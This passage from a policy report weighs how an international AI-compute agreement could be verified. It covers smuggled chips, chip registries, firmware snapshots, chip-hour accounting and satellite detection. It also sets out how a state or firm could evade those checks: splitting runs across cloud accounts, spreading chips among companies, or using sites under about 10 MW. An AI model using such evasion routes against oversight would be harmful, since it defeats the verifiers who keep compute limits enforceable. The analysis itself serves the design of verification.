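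Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for, which they offer as an approximate bound on the largest hidden cluster. This figure is their judgment about tracing that nobody has done yet. It is also about the size of an error that Epoch AI found in its own data in April 2026. Epoch had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from the "other" category, which inflated both that category and the world total by about 1 million H100e.

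### Chips smuggled into China

Researchers have studied smuggled chips more closely than any other part of the untraced stock. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. It is close to the 615,000 H100e that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives for SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, at the same date.

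Epoch AI made two separate estimates of the total number of smuggled chips, one based on chips leaving legal supply chains and the other on chips reaching buyers.

The diversion estimate starts from indictments and press investigations. Epoch AI listed cases from 2024 and 2025 that involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of the H100e total. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth 2.5 billion dollars (about 141,000 H100e), and Megaspeed's missing chips account for another 111,000 H100e. Courts have not yet ruled on many of the allegations. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors explicitly state only that servers worth 510 million dollars reached China, although Epoch AI interprets other passages as suggesting that at least half of the chips went there.

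Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered smuggling. The second adjustment has by far the larger effect. Epoch AI assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling has been discovered, with a median of 25 percent (one of its footnotes gives the upper end as 60 percent). It based these rates partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected. If the allegations behind the 282,000 were all accurate, the true total would be about 350,000 if they covered 80 percent of smuggling and 2.8 million if they covered 10 percent. After all adjustments, the diversion method gives a median of 530,000 H100e and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

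The resale estimate uses sales inside China, where selling such chips is legal, to estimate the same quantity. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells. It assumed 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and widened the range to between 20 and 200 for 2025, when journalists published fewer counts. Yearly sales per vendor ranged from about 200 to 12,000 chips, with a higher ceiling for the months of 2025 in which the United States blocked the H20. Some buyers arrange imports themselves, so Epoch AI scaled the result up, assuming that vendors handle about 82 percent of the trade. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

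Epoch AI combined the diversion and resale estimates by drawing random values from each distribution and averaging them, giving diversion more weight because its cases come with specific quantities. Averaging narrows the range, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and the combined low end of 290,000 is higher than the low end of either method. The narrower range is justified if the two methods err independently. If they share an error, for example because journalists miss the same kind of deal at both ends, the range should be wider. A verifier who needs a safe upper bound has reason to use the 2.3 million from the resale method.

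On the assumptions of the run-time table, 660,000 H100e could supply Grok 4's training compute in 22 days, but only if one organization controlled all the chips and could connect them. The smuggled chips went to many buyers, often a few hundred at a time. They entered China in breach of American law, but China could still declare them when it joined an agreement. For the purposes of the agreement, they would be hidden stock only if China left them out of its declaration.

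Smuggling does not raise the world total, because Nvidia had already sold the smuggled chips. Epoch AI assumes that few of them came from its largest customers, since most known smuggling routes ran through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies. Most smuggled chips would therefore be among the 3.36 million with other or unknown owners, and would make up about a fifth of that group.

#### How other estimates compare

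In a June 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, Grunewald and Fist used simulations to estimate how many chips were smuggled in 2024. The median was 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

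In October 2023, the same two researchers gave even odds that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median estimate for that year was eleven times higher, mainly because journalists had since found much larger deals. Estimates of this kind depend heavily on what has already been discovered.

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS figures to 2025. Epoch AI listed the results side by side in H100e, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

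| Period | Earlier estimates | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The estimates agree better on the number of chips than on their computing power. For both years together, Epoch AI estimates about 23 percent more chips but 47 percent more H100e, because it assumes that smugglers moved newer models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI took much of its resale method from the same source.

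Shipment records provide more direct evidence but far smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), a research organization that works from public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that traveled through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

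At the universities' price of about 30,000 dollars a chip, the shipments contained perhaps 450 chips. Together with the purchases, that is less than a tenth of 1 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume, because it counted only chips explicitly named in a document and its purchasing records covered just six months. The records confirm that restricted chips reach China by several routes, but a verifier cannot use them to tell whether the total is closer to 290,000 or 1.6 million chips.

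### What a 1 percent error is worth

The balance's main weakness is that it subtracts one very large number from another. A 1 percent error in a stock of 20.2 million H100e is about 200,000 H100e, enough to supply Grok 4's training compute in 72 days. The table converts the uncertainties described above into days in the same way.

| Quantity | H100e | Time to supply 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of the world stock | 200,000 | 72 days |
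| Smuggled chips, low end | 290,000 | 50 days |
| Smuggled chips, median | 660,000 | 22 days |
| Epoch AI's bookkeeping slip | 1 million | 15 days |
| Smuggled chips, high end | 1.6 million | 9 days |
| Other or unknown owners | 3.36 million | 4 days |

These times assume one owner, one cluster and 40 percent utilization, so the shortest of them are unrealistic. The table mainly shows how accurate the balance would have to be. To rule out an undeclared run of this size finishing within two years, a verifier would need to show that the hidden stock is no more than about 20,000 H100e, or 0.1 percent of the total. Public estimates of production are off by far more than that. Verifying the MIRI draft's ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would take still more precision, because 1,000 H100e, or 0.005 percent of the stock, could finish such a run in a month.

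A balance for one country covers fewer chips. China's official and smuggled chips together come to about 1.8 million H100e. One percent of that is 18,000 H100e, which would take more than two years to finish the run. But a national balance depends on how many chips cross the border, and the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling is more than five times the bottom. The Chinese total therefore can't be estimated to within 1 percent with present evidence.

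Better price data or company accounts could narrow these errors, but not to near 0.1 percent. A register that tracks each chip by serial number from the factory to a data center would let inspectors look for particular missing chips, so the error would no longer grow in proportion to the world stock.

### New chips and old chips

Koopmanschap and Barten treat controlling new chips and dealing with the hidden stock built up over years as separate tasks. In the scheme they describe, inspectors follow each new chip through fabrication, testing and packaging until a monitored data center installs it, and the parties presume that any transfer outside the system is forbidden. Even if this works completely, it only stops hidden stocks from growing and does not remove the chips already in them.

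They conclude that tracking new chips stays practical even if an agreement has to cover ever smaller amounts of compute, because every chip is made at one of a few plants. Existing chips get harder to find as the agreement extends to smaller facilities. But once inspectors can track new chips, they need to search for old ones only when a party joins, because no untracked chips can be added afterward. The accuracy of the first declaration therefore matters more than that of any later one.

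Old sales records are a poor way to check that declaration. Nvidia counts a chip as sold when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a company that assembles servers for someone else. Grunewald and Fist write that American chip firms often do not know where their chips end up. They attribute this partly to the law, which makes exporters criminally liable only for willful violations and so gives them little reason to find out.

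At the late-2025 rate, factories ship about 18 million H100e a year. If 1 percent of them went missing, the hidden stock would grow by 180,000 H100e in a year, enough for a training run of Grok 4's size in 80 days. A register that started a year later would miss all of those chips. If chips last as long as Epoch AI assumes, those hidden in 2025 would wear out between 2028 and 2031, but better training methods would reduce the number of chips a violator needs over the same years.

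### Registries and location checks in law and practice

No public register yet tracks AI chips from factory to user. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist proposed that the US Commerce Department require a notification whenever someone exports or re-exports a controlled chip or transfers its ownership. They also wanted chip designers to add software that would let owners prove their chips are not in China. At the time, the US had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

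The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, takes up the second idea. Its main provisions would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors and tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached a prohibited user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft allows three ways of establishing location: facility inspections, company attestations, and signals from the chip in response to a ping.

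Some of these methods would be much more useful to a verifier than others. An attestation is only the owner's claim, and a balance is supposed to test such claims. An inspection gives a reliable count, but only for one site on one day. Signals from the chips could keep a register current if they work reliably and nobody can fake them.

People disagree about whether the tracking requirements would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not answer a request for comment. Around the start of December, Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States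 to use its own location-tracking technology. The announcement makes it hard to defend the claim that tracking is infeasible, but it does not show how well the technology resists tampering.

The bill was close to passage at that point. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders agreed in early December to keep it in the final version, which both chambers still had to pass.

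Even if the act becomes law, it would serve American export controls, which require much less information than a treaty does. The United States would learn where some exported chips are. But the act would not give China a way to check how many chips American companies hold at home, or give either country a register of Huawei's production.

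## What verified use of declared data centers rules out

A chip that inspectors have counted in a declared data center is no longer part of the hidden stock, but its owner can still use it for a forbidden run. To rule that out, a verifier has to learn how many chips the site holds, what they computed, and what share of their time is unexplained. Multiplying that share by the number of chips gives the largest N the site could have contributed to an undeclared run.

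*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides the search for undeclared computing into two tasks. Verifiers have to check that owners' reports account for the work done in known clusters, and that no large clusters exist elsewhere. A violator has to get past only one of these checks and would presumably pick the weaker, so the agreement is about as reliable as its weaker check. If verifiers would catch misuse of declared chips 99 percent of the time but find a hidden cluster only 30 percent of the time, the overall chance of catching a violation is about 30 percent, and better meters in the declared data centers would not raise it.

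Evidence from declared data centers is not direct evidence about undeclared ones. Even if every hour of use at a declared data center is explained, its owner could have a second one that nobody reported.

### Shavit's proposal for checking what a chip did

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check a chip's past work without reading the owner's models or data. During training, each chip holds part of the model in its memory, and that part changes with every update. The chip's firmware (its built-in software) would interrupt the work at random moments and copy that part to the owner's storage. It would also compute a hash of the copy, a short code that in practice only that exact data could produce, and save the hash where the owner cannot change it. In Shavit's example, this happens about once every ten days.

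The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors later pick chips at random, confirm the serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. For each hash, the owner must produce a transcript of a run that leads to it. Verifiers test the transcript by repeating parts of the run, since repeating all of it would take as much compute as the original. If the transcript is genuine, they can see how large the run was and whether it broke a rule. Failing to produce a valid transcript counts against the owner, much as refusing to open the books does in a financial audit.

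The design needs a third part, supply-chain tracking, because inspectors can draw a random sample only from a complete list.

Shavit did not present the design as ready for use. Owners had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features the design requires. Firmware also cannot easily distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so some chips would need an exemption. The guarantee would then cover only chips that the owner lets inspectors monitor.

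### How many chips inspectors have to check

If a party misuses 5 percent of its declared chips, each random check has a 95 percent chance of missing them. The chance that 60 checks all miss is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5 percent, so 60 checks find at least one misused chip with 95 percent probability. For a misused share q, the number of checks needed for that probability is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q). This number hardly depends on the size of the fleet.

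The table applies this to a party with one million declared H100e, with run times at 40 percent utilization.

| Share of chips misused | H100e | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time to supply 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | Time to supply 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI draft's limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 60 | 289 days | 14 hours |
| 1% | 10,000 | 300 | 4 years | 3 days |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3,000 | 40 years | 29 days |

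Sampling works well against very large runs because finishing one soon requires many chips, which makes the run easy to detect. Sampling can also produce evidence of runs near the MIRI draft's limit, but inspectors who visit once a month would probably find it after the run had ended.

These numbers assume that every misused chip holds evidence. In Shavit's design, a chip holds evidence only if it saved a snapshot during the run. With one snapshot every ten days on average, 95 percent of misused chips would have at least one after a month, so inspectors would need about 62 checks instead of 60. Shavit also calculated that a violator who uses fewer chips for longer gains almost nothing, because inspectors then have more rounds to find them.

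A monthly round of about 60 checks would thus have a 95 percent chance of finding a trace of the 289-day run within its first month. That would leave more than eight months of warning, minus the time needed to examine the owner's records. But this works only if verifiers treat any snapshot the owner cannot explain as a violation. Under Shavit's formula, a snapshot taken before the run passes the legal limit does not prove a violation, so detection is guaranteed only for runs at least twice the limit, and only within a set time after they end. Shavit's remedy is to set the detection threshold at a fraction of the legal limit.

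A government could also make several companies contribute a few chips each, so that no single audit finds much. To counter this, Shavit proposes sampling from all the world's chips as if one owner held them. If there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need about 232,000 checks a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. That would take 232 inspectors at 1,000 checks each, and the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The stock Shavit assumed, equal to 30 million H100e, was a guess about the future in 2023 but is now close to the actual total.

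### Accounting for chip-hours

Baker and colleagues looked for a method that would not require trusting the chip itself. Their method, compute accounting, compares the computing a site could have done with the computing its owner can explain.

Verifiers first count the hours for which chips were active, for instance with a tamper-evident electricity meter on each server. They then check the owner's declared work by repeating random segments of it on computers they trust. Next they convert that work into chip-hours, by dividing the declared operations by the chip's peak speed and by the best utilization an operator could plausibly achieve. Whatever remains is unexplained:

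**unexplained share = 1 − declared operations / (active chip-hours × peak operations per hour × assumed utilization)**

Utilization is the hardest input to assume. According to Baker and colleagues, actual utilization ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. If the verifier assumes 50 percent and an honest operator achieves only 40 percent, a fifth of the operator's chip-hours are left unexplained. If the verifier assumes 40 percent to avoid such false alarms, an operator that achieves 50 percent could use a fifth of its chip-hours for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues prefer the high assumption and suggest helping honest operators become efficient enough to meet it.

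Scher and Thiergart describe two other ways to do the accounting. In the first, verifiers estimate the number of operations from the power that the chips draw. This estimate can exceed the operator's reported figure because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In their example, an operator reports a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A third of the measured operations would be missing from the report, so the rules would have to cap how much repetition an operator may claim. In the second method, verifiers compare the pattern of power use and data traffic over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce. Nobody yet knows how easily an operator could fake such a pattern.

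#### If 5 percent is unexplained

Suppose the accounting explains 95 percent of the computing time of one million declared H100e. The 95 percent is illustrative, and no real inspection has produced such a figure. The unexplained 5 percent equals 50,000 H100e running full time, which would take about 289 days to supply Grok 4's training compute.

The verifier can then state that no undeclared run of that size could finish on the declared chips in less than about 289 days, assuming 40 percent utilization. The real time is probably longer, because some of the unexplained hours will be idle time, breakdowns or bad records, and hours scattered over many machines can't be used as a single cluster. The bound falls quickly as the unexplained share grows. If 20 percent is unexplained, as with the honest operator above, the bound is 72 days. Raising it to two years would require explaining all but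 2 percent of the hours. The bound does not cover a run that combines the unexplained hours with hidden chips, which a party could also attempt.

Baker and colleagues recognize that such combinations can add up to a large violation, and they suggest a safety margin, such as setting each check's threshold at half the overall limit. They think outside measurement suits agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share. That probably means the early years of an agreement, before better training methods let developers do more with a small share of the chips.

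### Which parts exist

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes two ways for an owner to prove what its chips did without revealing the data involved. Both begin with a cryptographic commitment, a short code that prevents the owner from substituting different data later. In the first method, the chips produce the commitments through confidential computing, a security feature that lets parties run an agreed program on data neither can see. In the second, separate devices on the network produce commitments to all the traffic. In both, the owner later supplies the original data to a neutral data center that the parties built and secured together, where programs check the data against the rules and report only the result.

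*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the network approach. A verifier would record a timestamped hash of everything that enters or leaves a data center. If the owner can later show that its declared work matches those hashes, the verifier can conclude that the cluster did nothing else. Undeclared chips are "fully outside of the scope" of the paper.

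| Part | State | Time its proponents expect |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programs, staff interviews | In use in other fields | Short notice (Baker and colleagues) |
| Compute accounting | Meters exist, methods incomplete | Under a year (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Confidential computing | On some leading AI chips, with doubtful security | Rapid rollout possible (Harack and colleagues) |
| Separate monitoring devices | Designs and related technology | Perhaps several months of focused work (Harack and colleagues) |
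| New security features on chips | Proposals | Several years (Harack and colleagues) |
| Neutral data center | Does not exist | Part of an effort lasting a few years (Harack and colleagues) |

The shorter times call for some caution. The UK AI Security Institute has already used confidential computing in a pilot project to test an AI model privately, but the participants were cooperating, whereas a treaty has to work against a state that owns the chips and can take them apart. Baker and colleagues point out that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip in 2020, and they expect states to be able to get around the technical methods until much more research is done. Most of the problems they list had received little or no work by early 2025. Precise measurement might also need one sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors.

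Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-center computing as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. Five years seems a better planning figure than "under a year" because it refers to a whole verification system. Until such a system is running, a verifier who knows only the number of declared chips has to assume that all of them could be training a forbidden model.

### One run split across cloud accounts

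Many developers rent their chips. A customer could try to stay under a reporting threshold by splitting a large run across several accounts or companies, as people split bank deposits to avoid having them reported. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) examines whether cloud companies could recognize the pieces as one run.

Their method relies on records that cloud companies mostly already keep, such as what hardware a customer rented, for how long, and how much data and energy the job used. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, that these companies verify their customers' identities, and that they report large jobs to each other or to a regulator. Only part of that reporting exists today. The companies would first sort jobs into training, everyday use of finished models, and other computing, and then look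 for training jobs that belong together.

Seferis and Fist don't claim that this would stop a determined customer. They assume a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, and they count detection as successful if it forces the run to take three years or more, by which time frontier models will have advanced. For a run of Grok 4's size, that requires keeping undetected compute below about 13,000 H100e. The delay protects less if the aim is to keep everyone from reaching a fixed capability, because a slower run can still produce an equally capable model.

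As evidence, they note that experiments with training on loosely connected machines had used only about 32 chips, on models of up to a billion parameters, but Covenant-72B has since gone far beyond that. Detection therefore has to cover parts of a training run that happen at the same time as well as those that happen one after another.

Within its assumptions, the method can rule out that a customer assembled a large run from small rentals, but not that the cloud company or a government controlling it did so, because the company supplies the records. Baker and colleagues plan for the case in which the chip designer, cloud company and user all work together against the verifier. This is the relevant case for a treaty between states, under which the work of Seferis and Fist is mainly useful to a government that wants to keep its own companies in compliance.

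### If a party leaves openly

All these checks address concealment, but a party could also openly leave the agreement, send the inspectors home and use its declared chips for training. With one million H100e, it could match Grok 4's training compute in about two weeks, or in one week at full 8-bit speed. Verified use doesn't prevent this, but it does mean that, provided the run had not already begun, the other parties would know on the first day and have the full length of the run as warning time.

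Only a smaller fleet would lengthen these times. An agreement would have to limit a party to about 40,000 H100e to ensure that, if it openly defected, it would need at least a year to finish a run of this size. American negotiators wanted the same one-year margin for Iran's uranium. This limit is a small fraction of what the largest American owners already have.

Tom Davidson calls stockpiles of this kind "dry tinder" in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a 2026 critique published by the research organization Forethought. Plan A is a scenario from the AI Futures Project that pauses software progress from about 2030 but lets the number of chips keep growing. Total compute rises about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software, about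 five times faster. Davidson concludes that an explosion that would have taken a year might take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, or less than a day if it broke down in 2040. Companies would also have published training methods that the agreement forbids them to use, and a defector could adopt these at once. In the basic equation, the extra chips raise N and the better methods lower C.

A commenter on the forum version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that compute is not the only input, since more chips don't speed up an experiment that must run for a week to give a result. This is a good reason to doubt the single-day figure, and the limits on adding chips to one training run are another. But the main point still holds, because a larger stock of chips shortens every step that chips can speed up.

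Plan A proposes to make defection useless. The United States would place nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would place its own in Canada. Each side's chips would stop unless the other side kept sending them encrypted permission to continue. If one side broke the deal, the other would withhold permission and destroy the violator's data centers. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

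Davidson doubts that it would work. Detection might take days, which could be too long, and a defector might copy its models elsewhere before the attack. He worries most that a government might not go through with it. The fear of retaliation that stops each side from attacking in nuclear deterrence would here discourage the victim from enforcing the deal, because it would lose its own data centers if it destroyed the other side's. The inspection methods above may also be too slow. Shavit's example allows 30 days after a run ends, which suits today's chip stocks far better than those of Plan A.

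Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centers and chip factories and let software advance slowly. That would leave more time after an open withdrawal. But he concedes that software leaks to covert projects more easily than chips do, and that capability gained through more compute is probably safer than capability gained through new software. He is unsure which plan is better overall, though he leans toward limiting chips first because governments could allow more data centers later but would find it very hard to destroy existing ones.

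## What power, heat and satellite images can reveal

Undeclared chips still use electricity, and nearly all of it turns into heat that has to leave the building. At a large site, much of the power and cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. A government can take these pictures without permission from the country below, so a verifier can use them even for places that inspectors may not enter. The images help limit how many chips a party could run unnoticed, although they can't be used to count the chips directly.

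### From cooling fans to chips

For its public survey of AI data centers, Epoch AI combines satellite images with building permits and company statements. Its analysts look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. They then count the cooling units and their fans. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI has worked out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. That leads to the site's IT power, the electricity that its computing equipment can use:

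**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead**

The overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At one building in Google's Omaha data center, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The cooling water flow listed in the building's permit converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

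A second division turns power into chips:

**number of chips = IT power / (power of one chip × overhead for the equipment around it)**

Epoch AI sets this overhead at 1.74 for most chips not made by Nvidia, so it allows 1,740 watts for a 1,000-watt chip. At that rate, 100 MW would supply about 57,000 such chips. The chip type is usually a guess based on what the owner was buying one quarter before the site opened.

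Epoch AI says actual cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what its model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. It has not seen errors that large in practice. The predictions it could compare with other evidence fell between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value, and it expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. These checks somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned it on the same reference data. The model's estimates are also badly wrong if an analyst mistakes one kind of cooling for another. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

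Floor area provides a rougher check on power capacity. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), a study of 403 American sites, found that the two are highly correlated, and used a machine-learning model to estimate capacities that no source reported.

Even an exact power figure would leave the number of H100e uncertain, because chips differ in efficiency. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, *Google Omaha* and *Huawei Horinger* give the following ratios.

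| Site | IT power | H100e | Kilowatts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.8 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 0.8 |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.3 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 |

Suppose analysts find an undeclared site with 100 MW of IT power. It could supply Grok 4's training compute (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) in 117 days with chips as efficient as those in Abilene, or in 304 days with Huawei's chips. If the power estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the range widens to between 84 days and 14 months. A verifier who wants a safe lower bound on time has to assume the efficient chips and the higher power, unless other evidence shows which chips the owner could get.

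Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that images can still support broad estimates of capacity and independent checks on company announcements. It compared announcements with images for a site in the United Arab Emirates and for xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found that they did not always match. Heim and Pilz are still right about chip type, but their doubt about power now looks too strong, at least for large sites with visible cooling. Epoch AI had six sources for the total power of each building at Abilene, and their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW.

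### How much of the world's AI compute the survey covers

The survey has grown quickly. At its launch in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites with 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The latest estimate, for December 3, 2026, is 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because the total number of chips is also an estimate.

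The 46 percent coverage is not the share of hidden chips that satellites would find. Epoch AI usually learns that a data center exists from company announcements, news reports, other databases or social media, and then uses images to locate and measure it. For example, after a newspaper reported that Amazon had sites in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The developer of a secret site would not announce it, so this method would work less well.

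Chips may be missing from Epoch AI's survey without being hidden, because the survey mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can also miss sites under 100 MW, which may together hold a significant amount of compute.

Satellite images are more useful when a party still has to build its site. At Huawei's Horinger campus, analysts saw workers begin clearing land in October 2023 and judged the first building operational in June 2025, 20 months later. Their evidence that it was running was the colored streaks that moving cooling-fan blades leave in satellite images and, later, water vapor above the towers. Other parties could have more than a year of warning before training began if they noticed an undeclared site at the start of construction and recognized what it was. They would get no such warning about a site finished before monitoring started.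 Images also can't show whether a working site's chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

### Energy and power

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over time. A training run may draw enough power to stand out locally, even though its energy use is too small to notice in national statistics.

A training run with as much compute as Grok 4's would take about 350 million H100-hours. At one kilowatt per H100e, a round figure within the range above, it would use about 350 gigawatt-hours (GWh), regardless of the number of chips. That is about 0.07 percent of the estimated 485,000 GWh that data centers worldwide used in 2025.

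Such totals are not accurate enough to reveal the energy used by the run. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's survey, most of them in the United States, have a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, including cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI says that such sites typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average. Over a year, the difference between 60 and 80 percent is about 36 TWh, a hundred times the energy of the run. A run on declared chips would be even harder to see in the totals, because those chips would probably have used much of the same electricity for other work.

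Power depends on how many chips run at once:

| H100e at one site | Steady power | Time to supply 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 4 years | 350 GWh |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 145 days | 350 GWh |
| 500,000 | 500 MW | 29 days | 350 GWh |

A new customer that draws 100 MW day and night for five months is large enough for a local utility to notice. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night than by day, while a data center's use hardly varies. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have similarly steady loads. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. A verifier could therefore use utility records to list sites worth checking, but the records would not show which ones train AI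 models. A foreign verifier would also need the utility's cooperation, which a government in breach of the agreement would have good reason to refuse.

### The detection limit near 10 megawatts

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten, two researchers at the Existential Risk Observatory, tried to work out how small a site can be before outsiders are likely to overlook it. Of the parts of enforcement they examined, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as an agreement extends to smaller sites.

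They find that sites above about 10,000 H100e (10 MW) are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. Below that size, detection gets much harder, mainly because of cooling.

| Site | Power | Usual cooling | How common the equipment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rare on a building of this size |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
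| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | Found on 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100e fits in about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside a small building is unusual enough to attract attention. A site using one-tenth the power has cooling that looks like that of many ordinary buildings.

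The number of candidate sites also rises as the power threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. An inspectorate the size of the IAEA's could plausibly visit every site above 10 MW, but it could not keep up with all those above 0.1 MW. The larger count also leaves out other buildings that look like data centers from above.

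#### The classifier behind the figure

Much of the evidence for the 10 MW limit comes from a single classifier, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

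Four sites are too few to establish that the classifier can't detect small data centers. A classifier that finds half of them would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. Every miss was at or below 3.2 MW, so the result doesn't show how the software performs between 3.2 and 10 MW, and its true limit could be well under 10 MW. The perfect record above 10 MW is also hard to judge, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many sites it covers. If there were 20, for example, a classifier that misses one large site in eight would still have about a 7 percent chance of finding them all.

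Searching a whole country is also harder than recognizing a data center in a test image. If software wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of several million buildings would produce several thousand false alarms. Analysts would need other evidence to narrow the list of flagged buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure comes from a single open analysis. They think it shows that outsiders can detect 10 MW sites, but doesn't prove that smaller ones escape detection. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites with unpublished methods. Until a larger test shows otherwise, a verifier who wants a safe lower bound on training time should still assume that sites under 10 MW go undetected.

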